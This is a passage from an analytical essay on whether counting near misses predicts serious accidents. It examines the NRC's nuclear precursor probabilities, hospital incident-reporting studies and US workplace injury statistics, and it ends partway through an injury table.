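Flight-data monitoring fills some of the gaps that voluntary reports leave. Airlines search recordings from ordinary flights for events such as collision-avoidance commands, so the number they find doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. A national programme combines the data from 45 airlines and many other operators, removes the operators' names and lets each company compare itself with the rest. Its records include collision-avoidance commands from nearly every flight, but the milder traffic warnings from only about 42%. Only the milder warnings still worked at low altitude, and about half of the commercial aircraft using Washington National were not set up to record them. The programme identified some risk near two bridges further from the airport, but not where the aircraft collided.

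The FAA's automated risk system also estimates how dangerous each encounter was, using an index based on the current distance between two aircraft, how close they are likely to come and how fast they are approaching each other. This resembles weighting events by how severe they could have been, but it achieved little in Washington because reviewers judged the flagged encounters by other criteria.

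Airlines do pay some attention to totals. PSA Airlines tracked events per 10,000 flights and had a safety index that included emergencies, abandoned take-offs and runway incursions. Managers can use such a measure to spot a change within one airline, but PSA had not identified a heightened risk of colliding with a helicopter at Washington National through the index or its other reviews. Barnett accepts that safety professionals must learn whatever they can from every accident, but he objects to using the number of accidents to tell passengers how likely they are to die.

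The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of where such encounters happen. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data still exist. Notifying operators could help, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners.

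## Nuclear power: weighing precursors instead of counting them

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, without causing serious harm. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor's core melted. The first event was a precursor of the second because engineers could name the steps that separated it from a damaged core, and some engineers did so before the accident. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has looked for such events by calculating how likely each was to end in core damage.

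### A stuck valve at two plants

Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, and a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure high enough to prevent boiling. At both plants, the steam generators lost their water supply, the reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as intended but did not close again. The two events began almost identically, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day.

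| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | stuck open | stuck open |
| Pressurizer readings | water level rising, pressure falling | water level rising, pressure falling |
| Emergency cooling | operators interfered with it | operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 |
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | nearly full |
| Time until operators closed a backup valve | about 20 minutes | over 2 hours |
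| Result | no serious consequences | severe core damage |

Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. With the valve open at the top of the tank, the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators at Three Mile Island feared the system was too full and reduced the emergency cooling. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

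Davis-Besse escaped damage partly because its reactor was running at low power and its operators found the open valve sooner than those at Three Mile Island did. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also described the mistake operators were likely to make. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

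The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks when it licensed reactors and paid little attention to small leaks. Three Mile Island had even had its own warning when a relief valve stuck open at the same reactor on 29 March 1978, the day after the reactor first started up. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's director of research, lists the event.

Plants sent the regulator about 19,400 reports between 1969 and 1979. Counting them would not have helped, because somebody had to recognise the few that mattered.

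### From an event to a probability

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. An independent review group had recommended this kind of analysis the year before, as Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts. The programme treats a precursor as what Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, call a truncated accident sequence, and asks how likely the rest of the sequence was. Analysts proceed in four steps:

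1. They screen the reports that plants must file by law and select events that might have brought the core closer to damage.
2. They place each event in the plant's event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree for each system shows how it could fail, for example through a jammed valve or a faulty switch.
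3. They set the parts that failed to "failed", and give every other part its usual probability of failing.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, and add up the paths.

The result is the conditional core damage probability, which measures the potential severity of that event. If a part was broken but no disturbance occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

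Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every 20 years. Two diesel generators can then run the cooling pumps, and if both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core. Each of the three machines fails 1 time in 50, independently of the others, and the core is safe unless all three fail.

| Event | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power lost, no known faults | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 8 in a million |
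| Grid power lost, one diesel broken | 1 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 400 in a million |
| Grid power lost, both diesels broken | 1 × 1 × 0.02 | 20,000 in a million |
| One diesel broken for three months, grid power not lost | 0.0125 × (0.0004 − 0.000008) | increase of 4.9 in a million |
| One diesel broken for a week, grid power not lost | 0.00096 × (0.0004 − 0.000008) | increase of 0.4 in a million |

In the last two rows, the first number is the chance of losing grid power during the fault. A hundred week-long faults together carry about a tenth of the risk of one loss of grid power with a diesel generator already broken, yet by a simple count they would be a hundred times worse.

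The NRC has used a threshold of 1 in a million since 1987, so the three-month fault would be a precursor and the week-long fault would not. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. The threshold for actual disturbances is higher at some plants. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a 6 in a million chance of leading to core damage, but it wasn't a precursor because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

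The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in ten diesel failures had a cause that disabled both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the probability of losing both would be nearly six times as high.

### The first results and the industry's objection

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened the 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which were significant. They estimated that an average reactor would suffer severe core damage once in about 220 to 590 years of operation.

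Three events dominated the estimate. The accident at Three Mile Island had a probability of 1 because the core was damaged. A 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama had a probability of 0.39. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which a light bulb caused a loss of power to instruments, had a probability of 0.25. In one version of the calculation in Minogue's memo, these three events account for more than four fifths of the estimated frequency of core damage.

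The stuck valve at Davis-Besse ranks near the bottom of the 52. Converting its severity score in Minogue's list back to a probability gives about 1 in 800, which seems low for an event that so closely resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. The figure may be reasonable for a reactor at 9% power, but the danger to other reactors depended on what would happen at full power. Minogue also notes that risk models did not handle operators' "errors of commission" well. These are harmful actions, such as turning down a pump that is needed. Even after Three Mile Island, no one could have identified Davis-Besse as the accident's closest precedent from the probabilities alone.

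The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reanalysed the most serious events and concluded that the NRC's contractors had overstated the frequency of core damage by a factor of 30. In its view, the contractors had overlooked equipment that could have prevented damage, included irrelevant failures and given operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue replied that the difference fell to a factor of 4 to 7 when the same kinds of estimate were compared. He added that the institute wanted to count some 1,500 reactor-years of operation instead of 432 but had not looked for precursors in the extra years. Operators who improvise can also make an event worse, as those at Three Mile Island did when they turned a minor fault into a major accident.

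Some of the criticism was correct. After the owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin pointed out errors, the contractors reduced the probability for one event from about 1 in 56 to 1 in 8,300. A method that can be wrong by a factor of 150 may still distinguish a cable fire from a brief pump failure, but small differences in rank mean little. Minogue considered the list of serious events the programme's most reliable product and the estimate of the overall frequency of core damage its least reliable.

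The industry still gives lower probabilities than the NRC, but the gap has narrowed. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that it hardly has. The industry's probabilities averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten highest-ranked events in the 1982 report, and 12.7% for ten serious violations since 2000. But the first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the probability at 100%. For the other nine events, the industry's figures must have averaged only about 2% of the NRC's, so the gap has gone from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as especially serious, which favours cases where the NRC's estimate was high.

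The later record provides a rough check on these estimates. American reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without another core damage accident. The rates estimated for 1969–79 would imply about 7 to 18 accidents over that time. Sattison's much lower estimate for 1980–81, 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, would imply fewer than one. The absence of accidents fits the lower estimate, but it can't show whether reactors became safer after Three Mile Island or the first estimate was always too high.

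### What the recent figures show

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 10 precursors for 2024. Analysts screened 165 reports, examined 24 and classified nine as precursors. The tenth came from an inspection finding. Six of the 10 involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. One faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted twice because it affected two reactors. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

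From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two contributed 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Without the other 72, the number of precursors would have been 97% lower, but the risk only about 35% lower.

Hunter found no significant upward trend in the number of precursors and concluded that the NRC's oversight remains effective. This is weak evidence of effective oversight, because a trend in total risk would be hard to detect when two events dominate a decade's total. Sattison warned against using the annual reports to judge long-term trends in risk, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events. Some of the early totals also left out many potentially important events. In 1990,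 for example, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

The NRC also set a target for the programme's results of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). The agency calculates the probabilities by which it is judged, so it has a reason to keep them low. Lochbaum's comparison is somewhat reassuring, since the NRC's estimate was never lower than the industry's in the cases he examined.

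### The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the lid.

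The NRC routinely graded plants by colour on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and leakage, and Davis-Besse had been green, the best grade, on all of them. But there were signs of a leak, even though the measured leakage stayed within the permitted limit. Boric acid had built up on the lid for years, and deposits had repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor.

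After the discovery, the NRC calculated that the corrosion and related faults had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. But the NRC could calculate this only because somebody had found the damage. Sattison describes compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute", since NRC inspectors work at every plant and penalties are severe. The rules prevent much concealment, but staff can't report a fault they haven't recognised.

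Davis-Besse had stood out much earlier. Minogue's lists for 1969 to 1981 contain 60 significant precursors, and six occurred at this reactor, although it started only in 1977 and the country had about 70 reactors by 1981. This suggests that a plant with many serious precursors may have more trouble later. But it is one plant, picked in hindsight, and its staff and equipment changed over the following two decades.

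### Accidents outside the model

The calculations cover only accidents that analysts have included in the event trees. The first models started from four disturbances: a loss of water to the steam generators, a loss of grid power, a small leak of cooling water and a broken steam line. Analysts had to build new event trees for events that did not fit, such as the Browns Ferry fire.

Including a type of accident in a risk model isn't enough either. A 1975 government risk study had covered small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated. But the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing reactor designs.

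An event can also be important even when its estimated probability of core damage is low. In June 1980, the system for rapidly shutting down a reactor at Browns Ferry failed. Analysts put the probability of core damage at about 3 in 10,000, partly because the system had worked not long before and so could have been faulty for only a short time. The event was not on the list of the most serious precursors, but Minogue still thought it revealed something important about how reliable these systems were.

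The NRC's probabilities cover only core damage, so they do not measure how much an accident would harm people nearby. At Three Mile Island, 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped into the environment, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Most of the danger to the public therefore depended on barriers that the calculation leaves out.

These barriers failed at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where the designers had also underestimated the tsunami hazard. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then hit the plant, whose defences were designed for less than 6. The water flooded diesel generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. In the worked example, two diesels failed together 1 time in 2,500. That figure does not apply when one wave floods both, however accurately engineers have measured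 each machine's reliability.

As with the stuck valve, people had identified the danger of flooding before the accident, but the response fell short. In 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. In 2008, a study for Fukushima's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, estimated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres at the site, but the company did not raise its defences in time.

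Reports of ordinary failures could not have filled this gap. Natural events, mostly hurricanes and high winds, caused five of the 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024. Ten years of such records contain very little information about a wave that occurs once in several centuries.

### Are the largest accidents different?

Another approach estimates the danger from past accidents without modelling how they happened. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) did this in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* by studying how often nuclear incidents and accidents occurred and how severe they were. They found that the largest events were "statistically different from their smaller siblings", and they call such events dragon kings.

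The comparison starts from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very large accidents are not much rarer than moderately large ones. For damage above some minimum, the formula is:

probability that damage exceeds *x* = (minimum ÷ *x*)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an α of 0.4 for the cost of nuclear accidents, at which the largest accident causes about 60% of all the damage. At 0.4, an accident ten times as costly is only 2.5 times as rare. Out of 100 accidents costing at least $1 million, about 16 would cost at least $100 million and between two and three would cost at least $10 billion.

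The records would still form a pyramid, but the few accidents at the top would cause nearly all the damage. When α is below 1, the formula has no finite average cost, so the average calculated from the records tends to keep rising as more accidents are recorded. A regulator could halve the number of small accidents and barely change the total cost.

If the largest accidents are dragon kings, even this formula underestimates them, as would extrapolating from small accidents. There is a plausible physical reason why the largest accidents would differ. Unlike a small incident, a core that starts to melt can lead to a hydrogen explosion that damages the containment building and a release of radiation that forces a whole region to evacuate.

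The evidence for a separate class is limited because there have been so few very large accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* acknowledges that the shape of the data among the 20 largest events weakens its tests. It finds outliers in both cost and radiation released, but the two findings aren't independent because the same accidents appear in both datasets. Costs also depend on political decisions about evacuation and cleanup. The reactors differed too. Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, had no containment building like those at American plants, so its accident may stand out because of the plant's design.

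A broader objection is that past accidents are a poor guide to future ones because companies learn from them. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though people learn and adapt. But the frequency of nuclear incidents has not been stable. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. These are industry-wide totals, so the rise partly reflects the growing number of plants. Closer scrutiny after Three Mile Island may also have increased the number of incidents recorded.

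## Hospitals: when more reports can mean better safety

Hospitals mostly rely on nurses and doctors to report errors voluntarily, and most errors go unreported, whereas reporting at American nuclear plants is nearly complete. If hospitals differ more in their staff's willingness to report than in safety, a hospital with many reports may be no more dangerous than one with few, and it could even be safer.

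Medicine has its own terms for the layers of the pyramid. An adverse event is an injury caused by treatment rather than by the patient's illness. Many specialists reserve "near miss" for an error that somebody caught before it reached the patient. If the error reached the patient and only luck prevented an injury, they call it a no-harm event.

### Where the 300-to-1 figure came from

Barach and Small write in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000) that near misses occur "3-300 times more often than adverse events". They reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and steel, and interviewed the people who ran them.

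Barach and Small cite three sources for the figure. The first is a 1991 article by March, Sproull and Tamuz on how organisations learn from very rare events, and the second, by Battles and colleagues (1998), is about the design of medical reporting systems. Only the third, by Petersen and colleagues (1998), is a study of hospital care, and it tested a computer program that helped doctors hand over their patients. The lower end of the range may come from that hospital, but Barach and Small don't say which source supports which number.

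The upper end, 300, probably comes from Heinrich. James Battles told a federal advisory committee in January 2000 that he and his colleagues had looked at the "iceberg model" of accidents from the 1930s when they designed a reporting system for blood transfusion, according to the US health department's *Blood Safety Transcripts* (2000). This does not prove that he took the number from Heinrich. If he did, the comparison is wrong, because Heinrich counted 300 harmless accidents for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury. Adverse events include minor injuries, so his figures would give a ratio of 10 to 1.

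Wald and Shojania later repeated the "3 to 300" figure in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a review for a US government agency, citing Battles as well as Barach and Small. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) put near misses at 7 to 100 times the number of adverse events, citing Heinrich, Bird, Skiba and one medical study, by Bates and colleagues (1995). *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care in India, presented Heinrich's and Bird's industrial ratios directly. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cited a far higher estimate of about 7,700 near misses for each serious accident. People have since quoted 300 to 1 for AI too.

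### Ratios from hospital records

Some hospitals have counted their own harmless and harmful events, with very different results. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Transfusion Error Surveillance System (TESS)* covers only blood transfusion errors. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed ten years of incident reports from English hospitals. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* (Singh and Mahomed, 2023) examined 200 incidents at one South African hospital.

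| Records | Harmless events | Harmful events | Harmless events per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, transfusion errors, 2012–16 | 50,858 | 67 | 759 |
| England, all incidents, 2003–13 | 70.3% | 29.7% | 2.4 |
| South Africa, all incidents, 2018–21 | 55 | 145 | 0.4 |

The ratio in Canada is about 2,000 times the ratio in South Africa. Canadian staff record every error from the blood sample to the transfusion, and they catch 95% of these errors before they reach the patient. The South African records form an inverted pyramid, with only 19 near misses among the 200 incidents. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* found a similar shortage, with near misses making up 26% of reports. It suggests that staff find other incidents easier to recognise and consider it more important to report events that affect a patient.

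The kinds of event a database collects matter just as much. Wald and Shojania describe an American database of "sentinel events", meaning deaths, serious injuries and events that risked either. Over six years it collected 1,152 events, and the patient had died in 76% of them. An Australian scheme that invited anaesthetists to report any incident collected 2,000 reports, of which 2% involved a death. Because the two schemes collected different kinds of event, these percentages can't be used to compare how often incidents lead to death in American and Australian hospitals.

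### How much harm goes unreported

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding adverse events among the same patients. They drew a random sample of 795 adult admissions to three large American hospitals in October 2004 and checked:

- reports that staff had made voluntarily;
- the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches the diagnosis codes on hospital records;
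- the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers look through each patient's records for clues such as an antidote or an abnormal test result, and then investigate whether treatment caused an injury. A doctor confirms each finding.

American Medical News (2011) published the results by severity:

| Severity of the injury | Trigger tool | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
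| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, needed a longer stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports identified 1% of the 393 events and none of the deaths. They also misrepresented severity. Temporary and permanent injuries were equally common in the reports, but the reviewers found 41 times as many temporary injuries as permanent ones. At one hospital, a second team read the patients' complete files to establish who had suffered an adverse event. The trigger tool had identified 95% of those patients, the automated indicators 6% and the voluntary reports none.

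All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so poor management is not an obvious explanation. A death is hard to overlook in a mine, but hospital patients are already ill, and a death from treatment can look like a death from disease. The trigger tool finds only what somebody wrote down. The four voluntary reports are too few to show which kinds of injury staff are most likely to report.

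Other studies have also found that reports miss most of the harm. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Sari and colleagues checked case notes at an English hospital and found that the national reporting system had identified only 5% of the errors that caused harm. They also cite a 2012 finding by American government inspectors that hospitals' systems captured 14% of the adverse events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In a study that Wald and Shojania review, staff reported 6% of injuries from drugs and 8% of the serious ones, so they were barely more likely to report a serious injury than a mild one.

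The South African records may be even less complete. Staff there logged 4.4 incidents of all kinds per 10,000 days of patient care, while Classen and colleagues found about 910 adverse events in the same amount of care. If treatment injured patients as often in both places, the South African hospital recorded less than 1% of its injuries.

Patients' notes don't reveal most near misses, so researchers have to ask staff. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, most often a wrong count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of those 1,551 nurses, 31% had formally reported one. The nurses answered in bands such as "2–5 events". If we take the midpoint of each band, they reported roughly a fifth of the near misses they saw.

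Nurses have practical reasons for not reporting every near miss. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study, a nurse describes picking up the wrong bag of fluid on a busy shift, noticing and putting it back. Her hospital counted this as a near miss, but she said that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every one. Another interviewee said that nurses who spot an order in the wrong patient's chart just phone the doctor. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review, calls under-reporting a global phenomenon.

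### Do hospitals with more reports have more deaths?

England is a good place to test the predictive claim because it had a single national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, and the main hospital regulator used reporting rates to help judge safety. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) did an early test with data from about two years after reporting began. According to Howell and colleagues, the test found that hospitals with high reporting rates did not have worse outcomes. Hutchinson's team thought this was almost certainly because staff reported so little.

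Howell and colleagues later repeated the test with far more data, using 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts (organisations that each run one or more hospitals). They compared the trusts using data for 2011. The median trust had 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. The table shows how the reporting rate correlated with other measures. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

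| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

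The correlation between the reporting rate and the death rate was close to zero, at −0.01. With about 148 trusts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to +0.15, which rules out all but a weak correlation. The test of American airlines had too few carriers to rule out even a moderate one.

In the staff survey, trusts had significantly more reports where staff felt encouraged to report, but not where more staff had seen incidents. This is what one would expect if the count measured attitudes to reporting better than it measured errors. However, the correlation was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between trusts.

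The tables in Howell and colleagues' paper do not support their further conclusion that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, a pattern that would suggest frequent reporters are safer. The correlation of −0.15 is not significant, and the p-value rises to 0.49 after adjustment for staffing and other factors. The only significant result for claims is in the opposite direction, since trusts with more claims per bed had more reports of *harm*. The researchers suggest that staff may report an injury when they expect the patient to sue.

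The death rate is also an imperfect measure of safety. It counts everyone who dies in hospital or within 30 days of leaving, and Howell and colleagues acknowledge research showing that it is only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have prevented. A trust could have many preventable injuries and an ordinary death rate. The study therefore gives regulators good reason not to rank hospitals by their reports, but it can't show that reports are unrelated to safety.

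*Variation between hospitals in rates of reported transfusion reactions* (2013) tested whether a high reporting rate is a sign of safety, using data from 103 Dutch hospitals from 2006 to 2010. The third of hospitals that reported the most transfusion reactions had 4.2 times the odds of also reporting that a patient had received the wrong blood, compared with the third that reported the fewest (interval 1.3 to 13.7). The frequent reporters may have been more dangerous, or their staff may have been more conscientious about reporting both kinds of event, since both figures come from voluntary reports. Separating these explanations would require a count of wrong transfusions that doesn't depend on the people who report them.

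### What a rising count can mean

When the reporting rate is as low as 5%, it has plenty of room to grow, and changes in it can easily hide changes in safety. Suppose a ward makes 1,000 medication errors a year and staff report 50 of them. A new manager stops disciplining people who admit mistakes, and uses their reports to improve how the ward stores its drugs. The next year there are 800 errors and staff report 20% of them, so the count more than triples to 160 even though the ward is safer. On another ward with the same starting figures, errors double to 2,000, but overworked staff report only 2% of them, so the count falls from 50 to 40.

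Something like the first case happened at Parkland Hospital in Dallas. Harold Kaplan, who worked with Battles on the transfusion system, told the federal committee that reports rose tenfold after the hospital assured staff that it would not punish anyone for reporting. The increase lasted several years. Most of the new reports described the kind of mistake that staff used to catch when checking one another's work and fix without telling anyone. Kaplan gave no separate measure of errors, so his account doesn't show whether transfusions became safer.

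In England, staff filed 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Most of the growth must have come from wider use of the new reporting system, because the hospitals can't have become that much more dangerous in a decade.

Battles suggested that a hospital should aim for a high rate of detection and a falling severity of events, so more reports are a good sign if the events they describe are less serious. But average severity also falls when staff begin to report trivial errors they used to ignore, even if just as many patients are hurt. A better check is to repeat a review like the one by Classen and colleagues every year or two on a random sample of patients. If injuries in the sample fall while reports rise, the hospital has good evidence that both safety and reporting have improved.

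*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme for the same problem. Hospitals would divide the number of near misses by a measure of exposure, such as doses dispensed or units of blood, and compare the trend with injuries and staff surveys. They would also score each near miss for severity on a four-point scale and add up the scores. The paper illustrates the method only with invented data. If the scale runs from 1 to 4, the scoring also gives severe near misses too little weight, because four trivial ones count as much as one that could have killed the patient. By contrast, the nuclear regulator's probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand or more between precursors.

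Incident reports in England have been harder to compare over time since 2023, when Learn from Patient Safety Events replaced the old national database. A jump in the figures after that year could be caused by the new reporting forms. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, published in January 2026, notes that the old database filed near misses and no-harm events together under "no harm", so its millions of reports can't show how often staff caught an error and how often the patient was lucky. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022) also found several meanings of "near miss" in use in healthcare.

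### Which errors lead to harm

Of the 50,925 transfusion errors in Canada, 67 harmed a patient, or about 1 in 760. That average conceals large differences between the steps:

| Step where the error occurred | Errors | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the blood sample | 17,485 | at most 1 |
| Giving the transfusion | 7,040 | 15 |
| Requesting the blood product | fewer than 5,721 | 49 |

Errors in requesting blood caused nearly three quarters of the harm, although they were not among the three most common types. At least 1 in 117 of them hurt someone, compared with 1 in 470 errors in giving the transfusion. A hospital that prioritised the most common errors would start with those involving blood samples, which caused almost none of the recorded harm. Ignoring sample errors would still be unsafe, because a sample from the wrong patient can lead the laboratory to record the wrong blood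 group. Recorded harm is low partly because later checks catch these mistakes. If a hospital dropped those checks to save time, a mislabelled sample would immediately be more likely to cause serious harm.

Bates and colleagues found that modest medication overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones, according to the Institute of Medicine. Somebody usually notices and stops a massive overdose, but a modest one looks plausible and reaches the patient. Near-miss reports therefore over-represent the errors that are easy to spot. In the English data, reports from pharmacies had the highest odds of describing no harm, perhaps because pharmacists routinely check other people's prescriptions. Bates and colleagues also found that near misses and injuries had similar underlying causes, chiefly a lack of knowledge about the drugs. A hospital could learn from a near miss that its doctors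 need better information about a drug, but it couldn't tell from the number of near misses which doses are hurting patients.

Some errors are so rare and deadly that hospitals can learn about the risk only from the precursors of those particular errors. Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spine by mistake, the patient almost always dies. This can happen when the patient also needs a different drug injected into the spine. A vincristine syringe in the room before a spinal injection is a precursor, even if a nurse notices it and takes it away. A hospital can't judge this danger from its thousands of reports about falls or late doses. Its pharmacy can guard against the error by supplying vincristine in an infusion bag, which is hard to mistake for a spinal syringe.

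### Learning from a single report

The best case for near-miss reporting in hospitals holds whatever the ratio of minor to major incidents. The psychologist James Reason called near misses "free lessons" and argued in *Human error* (2000) that without analysing them, hospitals could not discover the traps that lead different people into the same mistake. Barach and Small add that staff have less to fear from reporting an error that hurt nobody, and that investigators can learn how someone caught it.

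Kaplan described one such trap to the federal committee. A technologist noticed that the number on a bag of donated blood was out of sequence. The numbers link each bag to its tests for infectious diseases, so a wrong number could have linked the blood to another donor's results. Someone had torn a strip of labels in the wrong place. Retraining that person would have achieved little, because the marks on the strip were hard to see and a wrong tear looked no different from a right one. This one report was enough to find the fault, and Kaplan's team printed a thick black line across the strip to show where to tear and make a wrong tear visible.

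He also warned against reacting to every report. In a system as complicated as a hospital, a hasty fix for one problem can create another. His team assessed 384 events, 72 of which could have had the most serious consequences. Even for most of these, the team decided to keep watching and change nothing yet.

The benefit to patients remains largely unmeasured. Wald and Shojania found no study establishing that incident reporting improves patient safety. Barach and Small stated that near misses and adverse events have the same patterns of causes, citing work on a chemical plant. Four years later, the Institute of Medicine wrote that this had not yet been established in healthcare, and the only documentation it could cite was Wright's railway thesis.

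Reports also can't help if nobody acts on them. As'ad cites reviews in which only a minority of reported incidents led to any change in how a hospital works. He proposes that hospitals track the share of near misses that lead to a change within 90 days, and the share of those changes still in place after 180 days. Unlike the number of reports, these figures would show whether anyone had used the information, but As'ad says it would take controlled studies of patients' outcomes to show whether the changes prevented injuries.

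## Factories and building sites: falling injuries, persistent deaths

Heinrich developed the pyramid for factories and other ordinary workplaces, where employers have recorded both injuries and deaths for decades. From 1992 to 2019, the rate of nonfatal injuries at work in the United States fell by 68.5%, while the death rate fell by only 30%, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2021). The number of recorded injuries per death therefore fell by more than half, which contradicts the ratio claim. Because both rates fell, the trend can't settle the intervention claim, and the same is true of the older American figures that Petersen and Roos used.

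The long series breaks in 2002 because new recording rules took effect that year. The table shows the last ten years, using injury figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and death counts from the Bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The Bureau has not yet published death counts for 2025.

| Year | Injuries, private industry (thousands) | Illnesses, private industry (thousands) | Deaths, all workers | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
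|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,720 | 138 | 5,190 | 3.6 |
| 2017 | 2,685 | 126 | 5,147 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 2,708 | 127 | 5,250 | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 2,687 | 127 | 5,333 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 2,110 | 545 | 4,764 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2,243 | 365 | 5,190 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 2,344 | 461 | 5,486 | 3.7 |
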